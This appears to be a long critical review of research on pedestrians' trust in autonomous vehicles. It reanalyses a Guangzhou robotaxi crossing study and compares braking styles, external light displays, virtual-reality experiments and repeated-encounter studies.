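The change in trust is positive above an Interaction score of about 4.3 (0.56 ÷ 0.13). Someone who scored 3 would lose 0.17 points of trust, someone who scored 5 would gain 0.09, and someone with the maximum of 7 would gain 0.35. Taken literally, these figures mean the experience made receptive people slightly more trusting and wary people slightly less so.

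In Deb's American survey, men averaged 3.81 on the Interaction subscale and women 3.25. If the Guangzhou participants had answered similarly, the reconstruction would give a small average fall in trust, not a rise. They may well have scored higher, since they had just crossed a road repeatedly without being hurt, but the paper doesn't report their average Interaction score either.

The reconstruction shouldn't be taken literally, because it relies on the reported slopes, and the coefficient of −0.31 in the table doesn't fit them. Adding −0.31 to 0.69 gives a slope of 0.38 after the crossings, and subtracting it gives 1.00, but the reported slope is 0.82. The −0.31 doesn't fit its own row either. For each of these terms, dividing the coefficient by its standard error and squaring the result should give F. The other four rows pass this check, allowing for rounding, but (−0.31 ÷ 0.34)² is 0.83,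 and the reported F is 7.26. A coefficient of 0.13 with a standard error of 0.048 would give roughly the reported F, so the row probably contains a mistake. The copy that Chang and colleagues keep on their university's website has the same figures, so any mistake isn't limited to one version of the paper.

Even with 0.13 in place of −0.31, the numbers don't quite agree. The model in effect fits a straight line to 33 people's changes in trust against their Interaction scores. Because no score is above 7, the ordinary standard error of the line's height at a score of zero can be at most seven times that of its slope. Here the two standard errors are 0.43 and 0.048, a ratio of about nine.

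If instead the timing row and the F of 7.26 are right, and Interaction scores were typically around 5, the slope would be about 0.23. Trust would then rise for everyone who scored above 2.4, which could be nearly all participants. The evidence that trust changed more favorably for receptive people is therefore much firmer than any estimate of the score at which gains turn into losses. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether wary people lost trust at all.

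### An impression recorded too late

The researchers suggest that the slope was steeper after the crossings because people arrived with an impression of AVs, the cars lived up to it, and the impression then had more influence on trust. This is plausible, but the Interaction score doesn't measure the impression people arrived with, because participants answered the PRQF after crossing, in the same sitting as the second trust scale.

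Suppose two men start with the same opinion of AVs. One has a pleasant 20 minutes, while the other spends most of his avoiding buses and finishes in a bad mood. The first man will probably give more favourable answers on both questionnaires. His higher Interaction score will then appear to predict his larger gain in trust, even though the pleasant 20 minutes raised both. This is more likely because the Interaction subscale itself includes statements about trust.

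The model's strongest predictor could therefore be partly a result of the experience whose effect it is meant to explain. If participants had answered the PRQF beforehand, along with the PBQ, the researchers could have tested whether people who were already receptive gained more trust.

Chang and colleagues explain the general rise in trust by arguing that trust builds gradually when a system performs well. They cite Muir and Moray, but operators' trust in that study hardly changed with experience alone. Two scores also can't show that the rise was gradual. Trust may have grown a little with every crossing, or it may have jumped the first time a robotaxi stopped, then stayed level for the next 19 minutes.

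### Did the cars reward careless walkers?

People who reported more errors as pedestrians trusted AVs more, by 0.09 points for each point on the Errors subscale. Trust also rose by 0.05 points for each point on the Positive subscale, which the researchers take to mean that less considerate walkers trusted AVs more. Both associations are small. Across the full range of the Errors subscale, from 1 to 6, trust differs by 0.45 points, and across the full range of the Positive subscale by 0.25, compared with about 4 for the Interaction subscale.

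Chang and colleagues propose an attractive explanation. When an error-prone pedestrian stepped out without paying attention or misjudged a gap, the mistake might have led to a near-crash with a human driver, but the AVs always responded safely. Each mistake therefore gave her another reason to think the AVs were reliable. A polite pedestrian who let the cars go first saw them give way less often, so her trust grew more slowly.

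This explains why trust would grow faster in some people than in others, but the model showed only a difference in how much trust they had. If careless walkers had gained more trust, the Errors slope would be steeper after the crossings than before. The researchers originally included a term for this, and another for the Positive subscale, but removed both because they were not significant. In the final model, an extra point on the Errors subscale goes with 0.09 more trust both before and after the crossings. In their abstract, the researchers nevertheless write that both subscales "significantly influenced trust change".

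The explanation could still be right even though the terms are missing from the model. With 33 people, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.47 or stronger. A correlation that strong would mean that Errors scores account for more than a fifth of the variation in people's changes in trust, which is a lot for four questions about walking. Careless walkers may have gained somewhat more trust than others without the model detecting it.

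However, careless walkers seem to be more confident about AVs even if they have never met one. Among Deb's American respondents, each extra point on the Errors subscale went with 0.25 more on the Interaction subscale, and people who reported more lapses or aggressive behaviour also scored higher. They answered in or before 2017, when very few of them could have crossed in front of a driverless car. Deb suggests that risky walkers would take advantage of the cars' detection and braking, which means they expect the cars to stop without having learned this at a crossing. The journal version, *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess pedestrian receptivity* (Deb, Strawderman and colleagues, 2017), lists violations instead of errors alongside lapses and aggression, so it is not clear which bad habits matter most.

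In Guangzhou too, people with high Errors scores may have arrived expecting traffic to stop for them. This would explain why their trust was already higher at the start, regardless of how the cars behaved.

The explanation fits the Positive subscale less well, because only one of that subscale's four statements is about letting a car go first. A pedestrian could do what other statements describe, such as thanking drivers and keeping to the right on the pavement, and still see every robotaxi stop for her. In Deb's survey, considerate walkers rated AVs slightly higher on the Safety subscale and did not differ reliably on the Interaction subscale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they trust AVs less. The Guangzhou result would fit better with Deb's if the Positive answers had not in fact been reversed before the analysis, because the Guangzhou coefficient would then mean that considerate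 walkers trusted AVs more.

Some of these results could also be due to chance. If none of the 19 original terms were related to trust, about one would still be expected to reach the 5% level. The Interaction subscale's F of 65 is too large to be luck. The Errors and Positive terms, both at p = .02, are much less secure, especially because the researchers calculated those p-values after dropping the weaker terms.

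Researchers could run a far better test with the drone footage. They could count how often each participant stepped out in front of an AV and made it brake, then check whether the people who did this most gained the most trust. That would measure what people did during the experiment instead of what they say they usually do. The two could differ because the instruction to cross as many times as possible may have made careful people bolder than usual.

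### Openness to new technology

People who like trying new technology may take to robotaxis quickly. The innovativeness scale measures whether someone looks for ways to experiment with a new technology, is usually the first among their peers to try it, enjoys experimenting, and is not hesitant. In Deb's survey, people with higher scores were more receptive to AVs on all three PRQF subscales, by 0.27 to 0.34 for each additional point on the innovativeness scale.

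In the Guangzhou experiment, innovativeness had no significant relation to trust, or to the change in trust, once the model accounted for the other questionnaires. But one of those questionnaires, the PRQF, includes the Interaction subscale, which innovativeness predicts. If openness to technology makes people more comfortable crossing in front of AVs, and that comfort goes with trust, then a model that already includes comfort leaves little for innovativeness to explain. The researchers could check this by refitting the model without the PRQF. Until somebody does, the result shows only that innovativeness adds little to what the PRQF already captures.

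In Wang and colleagues' study of passengers, those who scored higher on openness, a related "Big Five" personality trait, also trusted the robotaxi more. The final model likewise has no term for openness changing the effect of the ride, so more open passengers did not detectably gain more trust from it. Both studies are small, and neither gives much support to the idea that a fondness for new things makes trust grow faster.

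### How far the result reaches

The experiment had no comparison group to separate the effect of the AVs from the effects of practice, relief or the repeated questions. Other people from the same neighbourhood could have formed one by spending 20 minutes on the same crossing while Pony.ai's car stayed parked, though passing robotaxis would still have been hard to avoid.

The cars' behaviour also varied too little to show why trust rose. All the AVs prioritised safety and, by the researchers' account, consistently slowed or stopped when pedestrians approached. Trust may have risen because the cars gave way, because people got used to them, or both, and only an experiment that changes how the cars drive can separate these explanations. There were no failures, so the result applies to 20 minutes of faultless driving. Chang and colleagues recommend studying failures and near-crashes next.

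People normally cross a road once, to get somewhere, and can choose a different place if the traffic worries them. These participants were paid to cross as often as possible, and they wore sensors that reminded them they were being studied. The researchers acknowledge that both may have affected how people behaved. A wary pedestrian who would normally let every robotaxi pass had a reason to step out in front of one, so the experiment may have given her experiences she would avoid in daily life.

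The participants were also young. Fifteen were between 18 and 24, 16 were between 25 and 34, and the other two were over 55. In Deb's survey, people aged 18 to 30 averaged 3.80 on the Interaction subscale, compared with 3.35 for those aged 31 to 45 and 3.37 for those over 45. A sample of young adults is therefore probably more receptive at the start than the public, and in Guangzhou receptive people changed more favourably. The average rise among all pedestrians at that crossing could well be smaller. Two people over 55 are too few to support conclusions about older pedestrians, who walk more slowly and risk worse injuries in a collision.

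Some participants may have been crossing in front of robotaxis for months before the experiment. Chang and colleagues write that participants had not yet experienced the AV, but they don't report asking about earlier encounters, and they recruited people who lived near a zone where robotaxis were already in service. Any trust gained from earlier encounters would already be included in a participant's first trust score, so the experiment may have underestimated the effect of meeting a robotaxi on someone who has never seen one.

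The passenger study is clearer on this point, because Wang and colleagues accepted only people who had never ridden in an AV. After a 15-kilometre ride of about 40 minutes, the 30 passengers' trust had risen by 0.74 points on the 1-to-7 scale (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). There is no similarly usable estimate for the pedestrians. The passenger study has some of the same weaknesses, though. It too had no comparison group and no failures, and two experimenters rode in the car.

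Pony.ai helped dispatch the vehicles for the pedestrian experiment. The researchers acknowledge this and declare no conflict of interest, and their funding came from local government and a provincial laboratory. The Human-Integrated Systems Lab at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), which ran the study, lists the company among its partners. Researchers can hardly run this kind of experiment on a public road without a company's help, and there is no sign that Pony.ai influenced the analysis. But it had an interest in its car behaving well that day, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the experiment with another company's cars.

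### What the public road adds

The participants in Guangzhou made themselves vulnerable when they stepped off the kerb, because a robotaxi or one of the lorries could have put them in hospital if they made a mistake. A pedestrian in virtual reality can't be hit, and one on a closed site knows that the staff have planned the encounter and will not let a car hit her. The Guangzhou experiment is therefore evidence that trust can rise while people face real traffic, and not only when they know they are safe.

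The cars also drove themselves, whereas a hidden driver controls the car in a Wizard-of-Oz study. The robotaxis' software had to detect and respond to a person among buses, ordinary cars and other pedestrians, so participants based their opinions of the cars on what the software could do.

Mixed traffic also lets pedestrians compare robotaxis with human drivers. Someone waiting to cross may be impressed by a robotaxi that stops after two drivers have failed to, but would be less impressed on a street where everybody gives way. If trust in AVs partly depends on how local people drive, the same car could gain more trust in one city than in another. Researchers can't test this on a closed site with a single test car. The Guangzhou experiment hasn't tested it either, because the researchers couldn't control the other traffic and their model doesn't include it, but the drone recorded every vehicle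 that passed.

The recordings may prove more useful than the questionnaires. In a curriculum vitae, Yi (2025), one of the two first authors, describes a dataset on pedestrians and AVs that was under way from May 2024 and appears to include this experiment. It combines the drone's record of how people and vehicles moved, eye-tracking, measurements of brain and heart activity, and questionnaires on stress and perceived danger. Researchers could use such data to see whether people waited less and looked at the cars less as the session went on, and whether those changes were related to the trust they reported.

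The conference paper leaves out the physiological results for lack of space, and a fuller account does not seem to have followed. HKUST(GZ)'s *Publication List*, whose newest entries date from 2025, includes only the conference paper from the experiment. In March 2026, *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, a virtual reality study of people walking near automated shuttles, noted that no public dataset yet combined detailed eye-tracking with the paths of pedestrians around AVs, which left no direct way to check whether the study's findings held on a real road.

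## How the vehicle's driving changes trust

The Guangzhou researchers credited the rise in trust to the cars' safe behaviour, but all the robotaxis behaved in much the same way, so they had no other driving style to compare. Other researchers have varied how a car brakes, or put a light on it, and asked the same people about each version. These tests were single sessions on a quiet road, in a car park or in virtual reality, so their results concern first impressions more than lasting trust.

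### What a pedestrian can read from a car's motion

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, and a pedestrian wants to cross its lane. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide and she walks at 1.3 metres a second, she needs 2.7 seconds. A car 40 metres away will take 4.8 seconds to reach her, so she can get across even if it never brakes. From 20 metres it takes only 2.4 seconds, so she can't get across safely unless it slows down. Beyond about 22 metres she only has to judge the gap, but any closer and she has to trust the car to slow down.

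A pedestrian needs to see that the car is slowing, which is hard from far away. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how large a car looks from the kerb. Its apparent size is roughly proportional to one over the square of its distance, so at a steady speed its image grows eight times as fast at 20 metres as at 40. At 40 metres the image hardly grows whether or not the car is braking, so a car that brakes early has to keep braking for a while before anyone can notice.

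Harder braking is easier to see, but it may also suggest that the car noticed the pedestrian late. *Gentlemen on the Road*, a virtual reality experiment with 37 people in South Korea, gives a reason to doubt that gentle braking is always clear. Averaged across three vehicle sizes, people took 8.7 seconds to cross when the car braked firmly, 9.3 when it braked softly and 10.1 when it didn't yield. These differences are small compared with the variation between crossings, and the paper reports no trust ratings. The cars also drove at 20 km/h or less, so the result may not hold at ordinary town speeds.

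Even obvious braking can be ambiguous. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, point out that a car may slow down to yield, out of caution or out of uncertainty. Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, add the case of a car that slows before a turn, which a pedestrian could mistake for yielding.

Where the car stops also matters, because stopping three metres from a pedestrian leaves more room for error than stopping at her feet. But a stopped car can start again, and in a car park in Gothenburg, one of Habibovic and colleagues' participants could not tell whether a stationary car was about to accelerate.

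### Safe driving and predictable driving

A car is safe for a pedestrian if it stops for her, and predictable if she can tell early that it will. A car that always brakes at the last possible moment may never hit anyone, but each person who meets it for the first time spends several seconds wondering whether it will stop. Another car might slow down early and then drive on. Pedestrians would easily read the slowing as a sign that it was going to stop, and anyone who trusted that sign would be in danger.

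Izquierdo and colleagues separated the two qualities by having a car stop every time but start braking at different distances. It approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point. With constant braking, the deceleration is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance:

early braking: 8.33² ÷ (2 × 40) ≈ 0.87 m/s²

late braking: 8.33² ÷ (2 × 20) ≈ 1.74 m/s²

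The paper gives these as 0.86 and 1.73. The stopping time is twice the distance divided by the starting speed, which comes to 9.6 seconds for early braking and 4.8 for late braking. The same equations show how fast each car is going as it gets closer:

| Distance left to the stopping point | Early braking | Late braking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 20 m | 21 km/h | 30 km/h |
| 10 m | 15 km/h | 21 km/h |
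| 5 m | 11 km/h | 15 km/h |

By the 20-metre mark, the early-braking car has been slowing for 2.8 seconds and has lost almost a third of its speed. The late-braking car has given no sign of stopping and is already too close for the pedestrian to cross unless it slows down.

However, early braking can make a pedestrian wait longer. The late-braking car covers its first 20 metres at full speed in 2.4 seconds, so it stops 7.2 seconds after passing the 40-metre mark, while the early-braking car takes 9.6 seconds. A pedestrian who always waits for a complete stop will therefore wait 2.4 seconds longer for the car that brakes early. Early braking saves her time only if it persuades her to set off while the car is still moving.

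### Thirty-two people on a campus road

The experiment took place on a quiet single-lane road at the University of Alcalá in Spain. The car drove itself, with a backup driver at the wheel and a supervisor in the back. The researchers told participants that neither would intervene except in an emergency. In a preprint of the study, Izquierdo and colleagues add that a sun visor hid the driver. Participants stood with their backs to the road, turned round on a signal, walked towards the crossing and decided for themselves when to step out.

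A strip of lights on the front bumper was off in half of the test runs. In the others it glowed red while the car was cruising and turned green when the car began to brake. The researchers explained the colours beforehand, but they said only that green meant the car had detected something and was "acting accordingly", not that it would stop. To keep the danger believable, they began with a run in which the car did not stop. The four test runs followed in random order, and the car stopped in all of them.

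After each run, the 32 participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they had been that the car would yield. The paper prints how many people chose each answer, which gives these averages:

| | Light off | Light on |
|---|---|---|
| Early braking | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Late braking | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The car stopped in all four runs, so the differences come from how it stopped and what its light showed. Confidence was highest when the car braked early and showed the green light, and the light raised confidence with either kind of braking.

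Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that early braking increased confidence only when the light was on. Early braking raised average confidence by about 0.6 points without the light and 0.8 with it. Only the second increase was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the two are close in size, and the paper reports no test of whether they differ. With 32 people, early braking could easily have helped about equally in both cases.

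The researchers also recorded when each person entered the car's lane. People entered earliest when the car braked early and showed the green light. The car was then farther away, moving faster and more seconds from reaching them than in any of the other three conditions. At any given speed, a car that brakes half as hard is twice as far from its stopping point, so a pedestrian who always waits for the car to slow to 10 km/h would appear to step out earlier in front of the early-braking car, even without trusting it more. That can't explain the result with the light on, because people entered the lane while the car was moving faster than in the other conditions.

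When the car braked late, a green light raised people's reported confidence but did not make them enter the lane any sooner. A late-braking car with the light scored the same on the confidence scale as an early-braking car without it, but people entered the lane sooner for the early-braking car. The researchers infer that the risk people perceived in the car's motion influenced their decision more than the light did.

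The timing of the light may be part of the reason. It turned green when braking began, so in the late-braking runs it stayed red until the car was 20 metres from its stopping point. Pedestrians could have learned the same thing from the braking itself. A light that turned green before the car braked, for example at 40 metres when braking began at 20, might have worked better or worse, but the experiment didn't test one.

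### More confidence by the end of the session

Participants also rated their general confidence in interacting with an AV as a pedestrian before and after the experiment. Their confidence rose in 24 cases, fell in one and stayed the same in seven.

A sign test shows how unlikely this would be by chance. It ignores the seven people who didn't change and asks how often at least 24 of the other 25 would move upwards if rises and falls were equally likely. There are 2²⁵ possible patterns of rises and falls. In one of them everybody rises, and in 25 of them exactly one person falls:

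(1 + 25) ÷ 2²⁵ ≈ 0.0000008

Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction gives about 0.0000015. Even if all seven unchanged answers had fallen, the two-sided probability would be about 0.007. So people's answers did go up, but the test does not measure the size of the rise or identify its cause.

There are several possible reasons besides watching the car yield. Everyone in the experiment also rode in the car as a passenger, half before their turn as a pedestrian and half after, and answered the final questionnaire once they had done both. Passengers saw a screen put a red box around the person at the crossing, so they learned that the car can detect pedestrians, which is hard to learn from the kerb. The researchers found no consistent difference between people who rode first and people who walked first. But they compared answers about individual runs, with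 only 16 people in each group, and both groups had been passengers by the final questionnaire.

The experiment had no comparison group, so the scores could have risen because participants had practice and answered the same question again. Before the experiment, 13 of the 32 chose 4, the midpoint of the scale, perhaps because they had no opinion. The participants included university staff, friends and relatives, some of whom may have wanted the project to go well. Each person met both kinds of braking, with and without the light, so the overall rise can't be attributed to any one of these conditions, and only the ratings given after each run are evidence about driving style.

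### Three driving styles in virtual reality

Izquierdo and colleagues' late braking was still mild, and they describe both kinds as very conservative. In virtual reality, researchers can make a car drive badly without putting anyone at risk. The virtual street that Jayaraman and colleagues built for their 30 participants had three driving styles, all starting from 15.6 metres a second (35 mph):

| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
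|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car starts to react | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Time to cover that distance at full speed | 3.2 s | 1.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Speed when someone is waiting to cross | 4 m/s | 7 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| When someone is in the car's lane | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Gap left when stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |

All three styles were designed to be safe and to differ in how early a pedestrian could tell what the car would do, but the published settings for the aggressive car don't quite fit that design. Its listed maximum acceleration is 8 m/s². If the same limit applied to braking, the car would need about 15 metres to stop from full speed, but it started to react 10 metres from the pedestrian. To stop a metre short, it would have had to brake at 13.5 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. Either the virtual car braked harder than 8 m/s² or some of the aggressive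 cars didn't stop in time.

Participants noticed the differences between the three driving styles, rating their aggressiveness at 2.67, 3.44 and 4.24 on a scale from 1 to 7. The more aggressive they found the driving, the less they trusted the car. The correlation of −0.47 is fairly strong and accounts for about 22% of the variation in trust ratings.

However, this figure is based on how aggressive participants thought the car was. The driving style the researchers programmed had a correlation with trust of only −0.08, which was not significant. They reasonably used perceived aggressiveness in their main model because they considered it closer to what people experienced, but this weakens the case that the driving caused the loss of trust. Participants rated aggressiveness and trust in the same questionnaire after each condition, so anyone who disliked the car for another reason, such as a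 near miss caused by their own mistake, could have rated it as both more aggressive and less trustworthy.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper gives two sets of coefficients. The text gives −0.17 for perceived aggressiveness, 0.53 for the presence of a traffic light, and 0.38 for their product. The table for the full model gives −1.08, 0.41 and 0.40 for the same terms. The first two coefficients in the text may come from a simpler model without the product term. In both sets, aggressive driving went with lower trust, a traffic light went with higher trust, and the driving mattered less when a light was present.

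The traffic light result is clearer causal evidence, because the researchers controlled who encountered a light and when, and its presence didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The presence of a light correlated with trust at 0.33. Given the spread of the ratings, people trusted the cars about 0.7 points more on the seven-point scale when there was a light.

According to Jayaraman and colleagues, driving style affected trust less at a light because people expect AVs to obey it. This is plausible, but the light also changed how the cars drove. When a participant pressed the button, the light turned red for 15 seconds and every car stopped, including the aggressive ones. People who used the button therefore saw less difference between the styles, whatever they expected. A ceiling effect could also have contributed, since average trust was already 5.68 out of 7, which left little room for good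 driving to raise it at a light.

Driving style also makes gaze harder to use as a sign of trust. People who trusted a car more tended to look at it less as they crossed, but participants spent 25% of their time looking at approaching cars when the cars drove defensively and 13% when they drove aggressively. Defensive cars slow down and take longer to go by, so there is more to watch.

The same paper proposes that a car could estimate a pedestrian's trust from such signs and adjust its driving, becoming more aggressive if she trusts it too much. No correlation between gaze and trust was stronger than 0.44, so the car would often misjudge her trust. Its driving would also be harder for everyone else at the kerb to predict.

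### Do external displays add anything?

If a car's motion is slow to reveal what it will do, a light or symbol might reveal it faster. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications about external displays and found that researchers still disagree about whether cars need them.

The sceptics argue that pedestrians already rely mainly on a car's motion, so they don't need a display to make up for the missing driver. A display also competes for attention and may lead people to rely on it too much. Supporters reply that it can correct misreadings of the car's motion, replace eye contact and show things that motion can't, such as whether the car is driving itself. Both sides agree that motion matters, but they disagree about the cases where it is ambiguous and how common those are.

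Habibovic and colleagues' experiment in the Gothenburg car park is good evidence for supporters of external signals, because the car's motion stayed the same while the signals changed. In this Wizard-of-Oz study of 24 people, the car approached at about 12 km/h, began braking about 10 metres from the crossing point and stopped about 3 metres short of it, a gentle deceleration of about 0.8 m/s². The median rating of perceived safety was 5 out of 5 when a visible driver looked at the pedestrian. It fell to 3 when the car seemed to be driving itself, and returned to 5 when a strip of light on the same car's windscreen showed that it was about to yield.

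These pedestrians felt less safe with gentle braking alone than with an attentive driver, but adding the light removed the difference. In the self-driving condition, however, the person in what looked like the driver's seat was reading a newspaper. Some of the drop to 3 may have been a reaction to that, and an empty seat might have produced a different rating. The researchers had also taught participants what the light meant, and pedestrians on an ordinary street don't get that training.

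In newer virtual reality experiments, displays also help. Colley and colleagues had 40 people meet AVs as pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, with and without a pulsing cyan band of light that showed the car was yielding. The band raised trust and perceived safety in all three roles and lowered mental effort. The researchers tested only encounters in which the AV yielded, because they consider its motion most ambiguous then. Their result therefore applies to a display that is always correct and is used where it helps most.

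Most displays show only whether a vehicle will yield. A display that shows where the vehicle is going may suit shared spaces, where pedestrians and vehicles mix without kerbs or clear rights of way. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used virtual reality to test a display that projects the vehicle's intended path onto the ground up to three seconds ahead. At the vehicles' top speed of 10 km/h, the projected path is about 8 metres long.

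Eighteen people, 16 of them women and none older than 34, walked among several small AVs with and without the projection, and among fewer AVs with it. When there were several vehicles, the projection raised trust (F = 17.7, p < .001), with a *d* of about 1.0 (√17.7 ÷ √18). That is a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain because the sample was small and narrow.

The projections did not always help. In the interviews, nine of the 18 participants said their trust dropped when vehicles changed from one kind of movement to another, because they couldn't interpret the new projections quickly enough. Seven had trouble telling whether a vehicle was slowing or stopping when several paths were visible. A path on the ground shows direction more clearly than speed, and eight participants asked for more information about speed. Eight also felt that the projected paths intruded on space that should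 belong to pedestrians.

Without the projection, some participants completely misread the vehicle's motion. One thought a vehicle that was stopping to yield had broken down. This supports Colley and colleagues' point about ambiguity, at least at walking pace, where a vehicle has little speed to lose and its braking is hard to see.

Tran and colleagues give a reason for caution about all the virtual reality results. They cite an earlier review which found that virtual reality studies tend to show clear benefits from displays, while studies using physical prototypes or Wizard-of-Oz methods show more mixed results. The display is often the most conspicuous thing in a headset scene, but on a bright street it competes with sunlight, shop signs and other traffic.

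Companies have chosen different ways for their cars to signal to people. Tran and colleagues report that Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on the car's motion in China, and they found no widely deployed display of intent there. Waymo first used the dome on its roof to help passengers find their car, and by 2023 the dome also showed symbols that warn of people crossing. The roof lights on the cars in Guangzhou showed only that the cars were driving themselves, so participants there could learn the cars' intentions only from how the cars moved.

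A United Nations rule on vehicle lighting narrows the choice further by allowing only white symbols in projections onto the road, and Yue and colleagues' projected path was cyan. Researchers mostly agree that a display should describe what the car is doing and leave the decision to the pedestrian, because the car can't guarantee what traffic in the next lane will do. Even then, a pedestrian who hasn't had the display explained could take a green light on the bumper to mean either that she may go or that the car is about to. Habibovic and colleagues avoided green because people associate it with traffic lights, and Izquierdo and colleagues chose it for the same reason.

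### When the display and the motion disagree

A working display can signal that a car will yield before the car starts to slow down. In a smaller experiment at the edge of a road, Habibovic and colleagues switched on the yielding signal when the car was 45 metres away, but the car kept a steady 12 km/h until it was 20 metres away. The light was therefore on for about seven and a half seconds before the car's movement changed. The researchers asked nine people whether they would have started to cross before the car stopped. One said yes without the light, and three did with it. Nine people are too few for firm conclusions, but even with the light, most of them wanted to see the car stop.

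The campus experiment in Spain had a similar result. When the car braked late, the green light and the braking gave the same signal, but the car was close and still moving fast. The light made people report more confidence, but they waited as long as they would have without it. Both results suggest that a display can change how people feel about a car sooner than it changes what they do in front of it.

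This caution is sensible because wrongly ignoring the light delays a pedestrian by a few seconds, while wrongly believing it may lead her to step in front of a car that isn't going to stop. As long as she can see the car, it makes sense for her to rely on its motion over the display, and to use the display as a hint about what to look for.

Neither experiment included the hardest case, in which the display signals that the car will yield but the car drives on. Researchers have studied such conflicts, but only 14 of the publications that Tran and colleagues reviewed examined malfunctions, misleading signals or overtrust. Experience may also matter. These participants had known the displays for less than two hours, and people who have seen accurate signals for several days may stop checking them against the car's speed.

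## What repeated encounters add

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and many measured trust only at the beginning and the end. They can't show whether the tenth encounter with a self-driving car changes a pedestrian's trust in any way the first did not.

People who live where robotaxis run may meet hundreds of them, so it matters whether trust keeps growing with each encounter. If it does, residents will end up far more trusting than anyone in an experiment. But if trust levels off after three or four encounters, the trust people show after twenty minutes at a crossing in Guangzhou is a fair guide to how much they would trust the cars after living near them for a year.

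### What each safe encounter could teach

Some simple arithmetic shows why later encounters might add less than early ones. Suppose a pedestrian has never met a robotaxi but starts with an opinion worth *a* good encounters and *b* bad ones. She then expects the car to behave safely in this share of encounters:

expected reliability = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Each safe encounter adds 1 to *a*. If she starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, her expectation rises like this:

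| Safe encounters | Expected reliability | Added by the latest one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | – |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.003 |

The first safe encounter adds seven times as much to a pedestrian's trust as the tenth. After *n* safe encounters, her remaining doubt is 2 ÷ (5 + *n*), so halving it requires doubling 5 + *n*. Her doubt falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after five encounters. Halving it again takes ten more, and the next halving takes another twenty.

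These numbers only illustrate how gains can flatten. Nobody has fitted them to pedestrians, and they depend heavily on how firmly a person holds their initial opinion. A man with *a* = 30 and *b* = 20 also starts at 0.60, but he needs ten safe encounters to reach 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67, which the woman reached after one. Two people can therefore give the same answer before an experiment, see the same cars and leave with quite different opinions.

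The model also predicts that doubters gain more trust than enthusiasts. Someone who starts at 0.90, with *a* = 9 and *b* = 1, reaches 0.95 after ten safe encounters, a gain of 0.05 against the woman's 0.27. In Guangzhou, however, trust changed more favourably in people with higher receptivity scores, although they answered that questionnaire only after crossing. If the pattern is real, the model is incomplete. It assumes everybody counts a stop as a good encounter, but a wary person may put it down to luck or to the man in the front seat.

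A run of good encounters is also weaker evidence than it may seem. The woman in the example would need 1,995 safe encounters, or nearly three years at two a day, to expect safe behaviour 99.9% of the time. If she trusts robotaxis that much after a week, she must have other grounds, such as what she believes about the sensors or the company.

### The same gain with an ordinary car

Joisten, Theobald and Abendroth (2022), in *Pedestrians’ Crossing Decisions While Interacting With Automated Vehicles*, brought the same people to a controlled site on three days within a five-day period. Their Wizard-of-Oz study used one car as both an ordinary car, with a visible driver, and a supposed AV, with a band of lights on the roof and a driver hidden inside a seat.

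In each session, participants faced the ordinary car four times and then the supposed AV 20 times. The car always approached at 20 km/h. In half the runs it began to brake 22 metres away and stopped about a metre from the participant, and in the other half it drove past without slowing. Participants stayed where they were and held down a button while they felt safe to cross. Their safety score is the share of the car's approach, between 40 and 2 metres away, during which they held the button.

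Of the 21 people who took part, all aged 21 to 26, three found out about the hidden driver and one did not finish, which left 17. These are their average scores, in the order in which they met the vehicles:

| Session and vehicle | Car yielded | Car did not yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary car | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 1, supposed AV | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 2, ordinary car | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 2, supposed AV | 0.83 | 0.47 |
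| 3, ordinary car | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 3, supposed AV | 0.86 | 0.49 |

When the car did not yield, the scores stayed flat. Half of the participants had released the button by the time it was about 20 metres away, and nobody felt safe once it was within 10 metres. By the end of the third session, each person had watched the supposed AV drive past about 30 times without feeling any safer in front of it. If exposure alone made people feel safer, the scores should have risen whether or not the car yielded.

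It also makes sense that scores for cars that kept their speed stayed flat. Stepping in front of such a car is just as dangerous after repeated encounters, so anyone who felt safer would have been mistaken. The same participants met yielding cars in the same sessions, and whatever they learned from those did not make them careless around cars that didn't yield.

When the car yielded, the safety score for the supposed AV rose from 0.80 to 0.86 over the three sessions, which was not a significant increase (p = .087). The score for the ordinary car rose significantly, from 0.70 to 0.84. Over the 38 metres used for scoring, these gains mean that people held the button for about 2 metres more in front of the supposed AV and 5 metres more in front of the ordinary car. The gain was clearly not specific to AVs, but a researcher who had tested only the supposed AV might have reported a promising trend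 in how people get used to automation.

The comparison is flawed because the ordinary car always came first. At the start of the first session, people were still getting used to the button, the site and the way the car braked, which would have lowered the ordinary car's score. Joisten and colleagues acknowledge that the order may explain why people felt safer with the supposed AV in that session.

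Read from top to bottom, the yielding column looks like a single learning curve: 0.70, 0.80, 0.80, 0.83, 0.84, 0.86. The score never falls when participants switch from one vehicle to the other, and most of the gain comes early. Participants seem to have been learning how this car brakes at this site, and the apparent absence of a driver seems to have made little difference. This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on six averages from 17 people and each block with the ordinary car had only two yielding runs.

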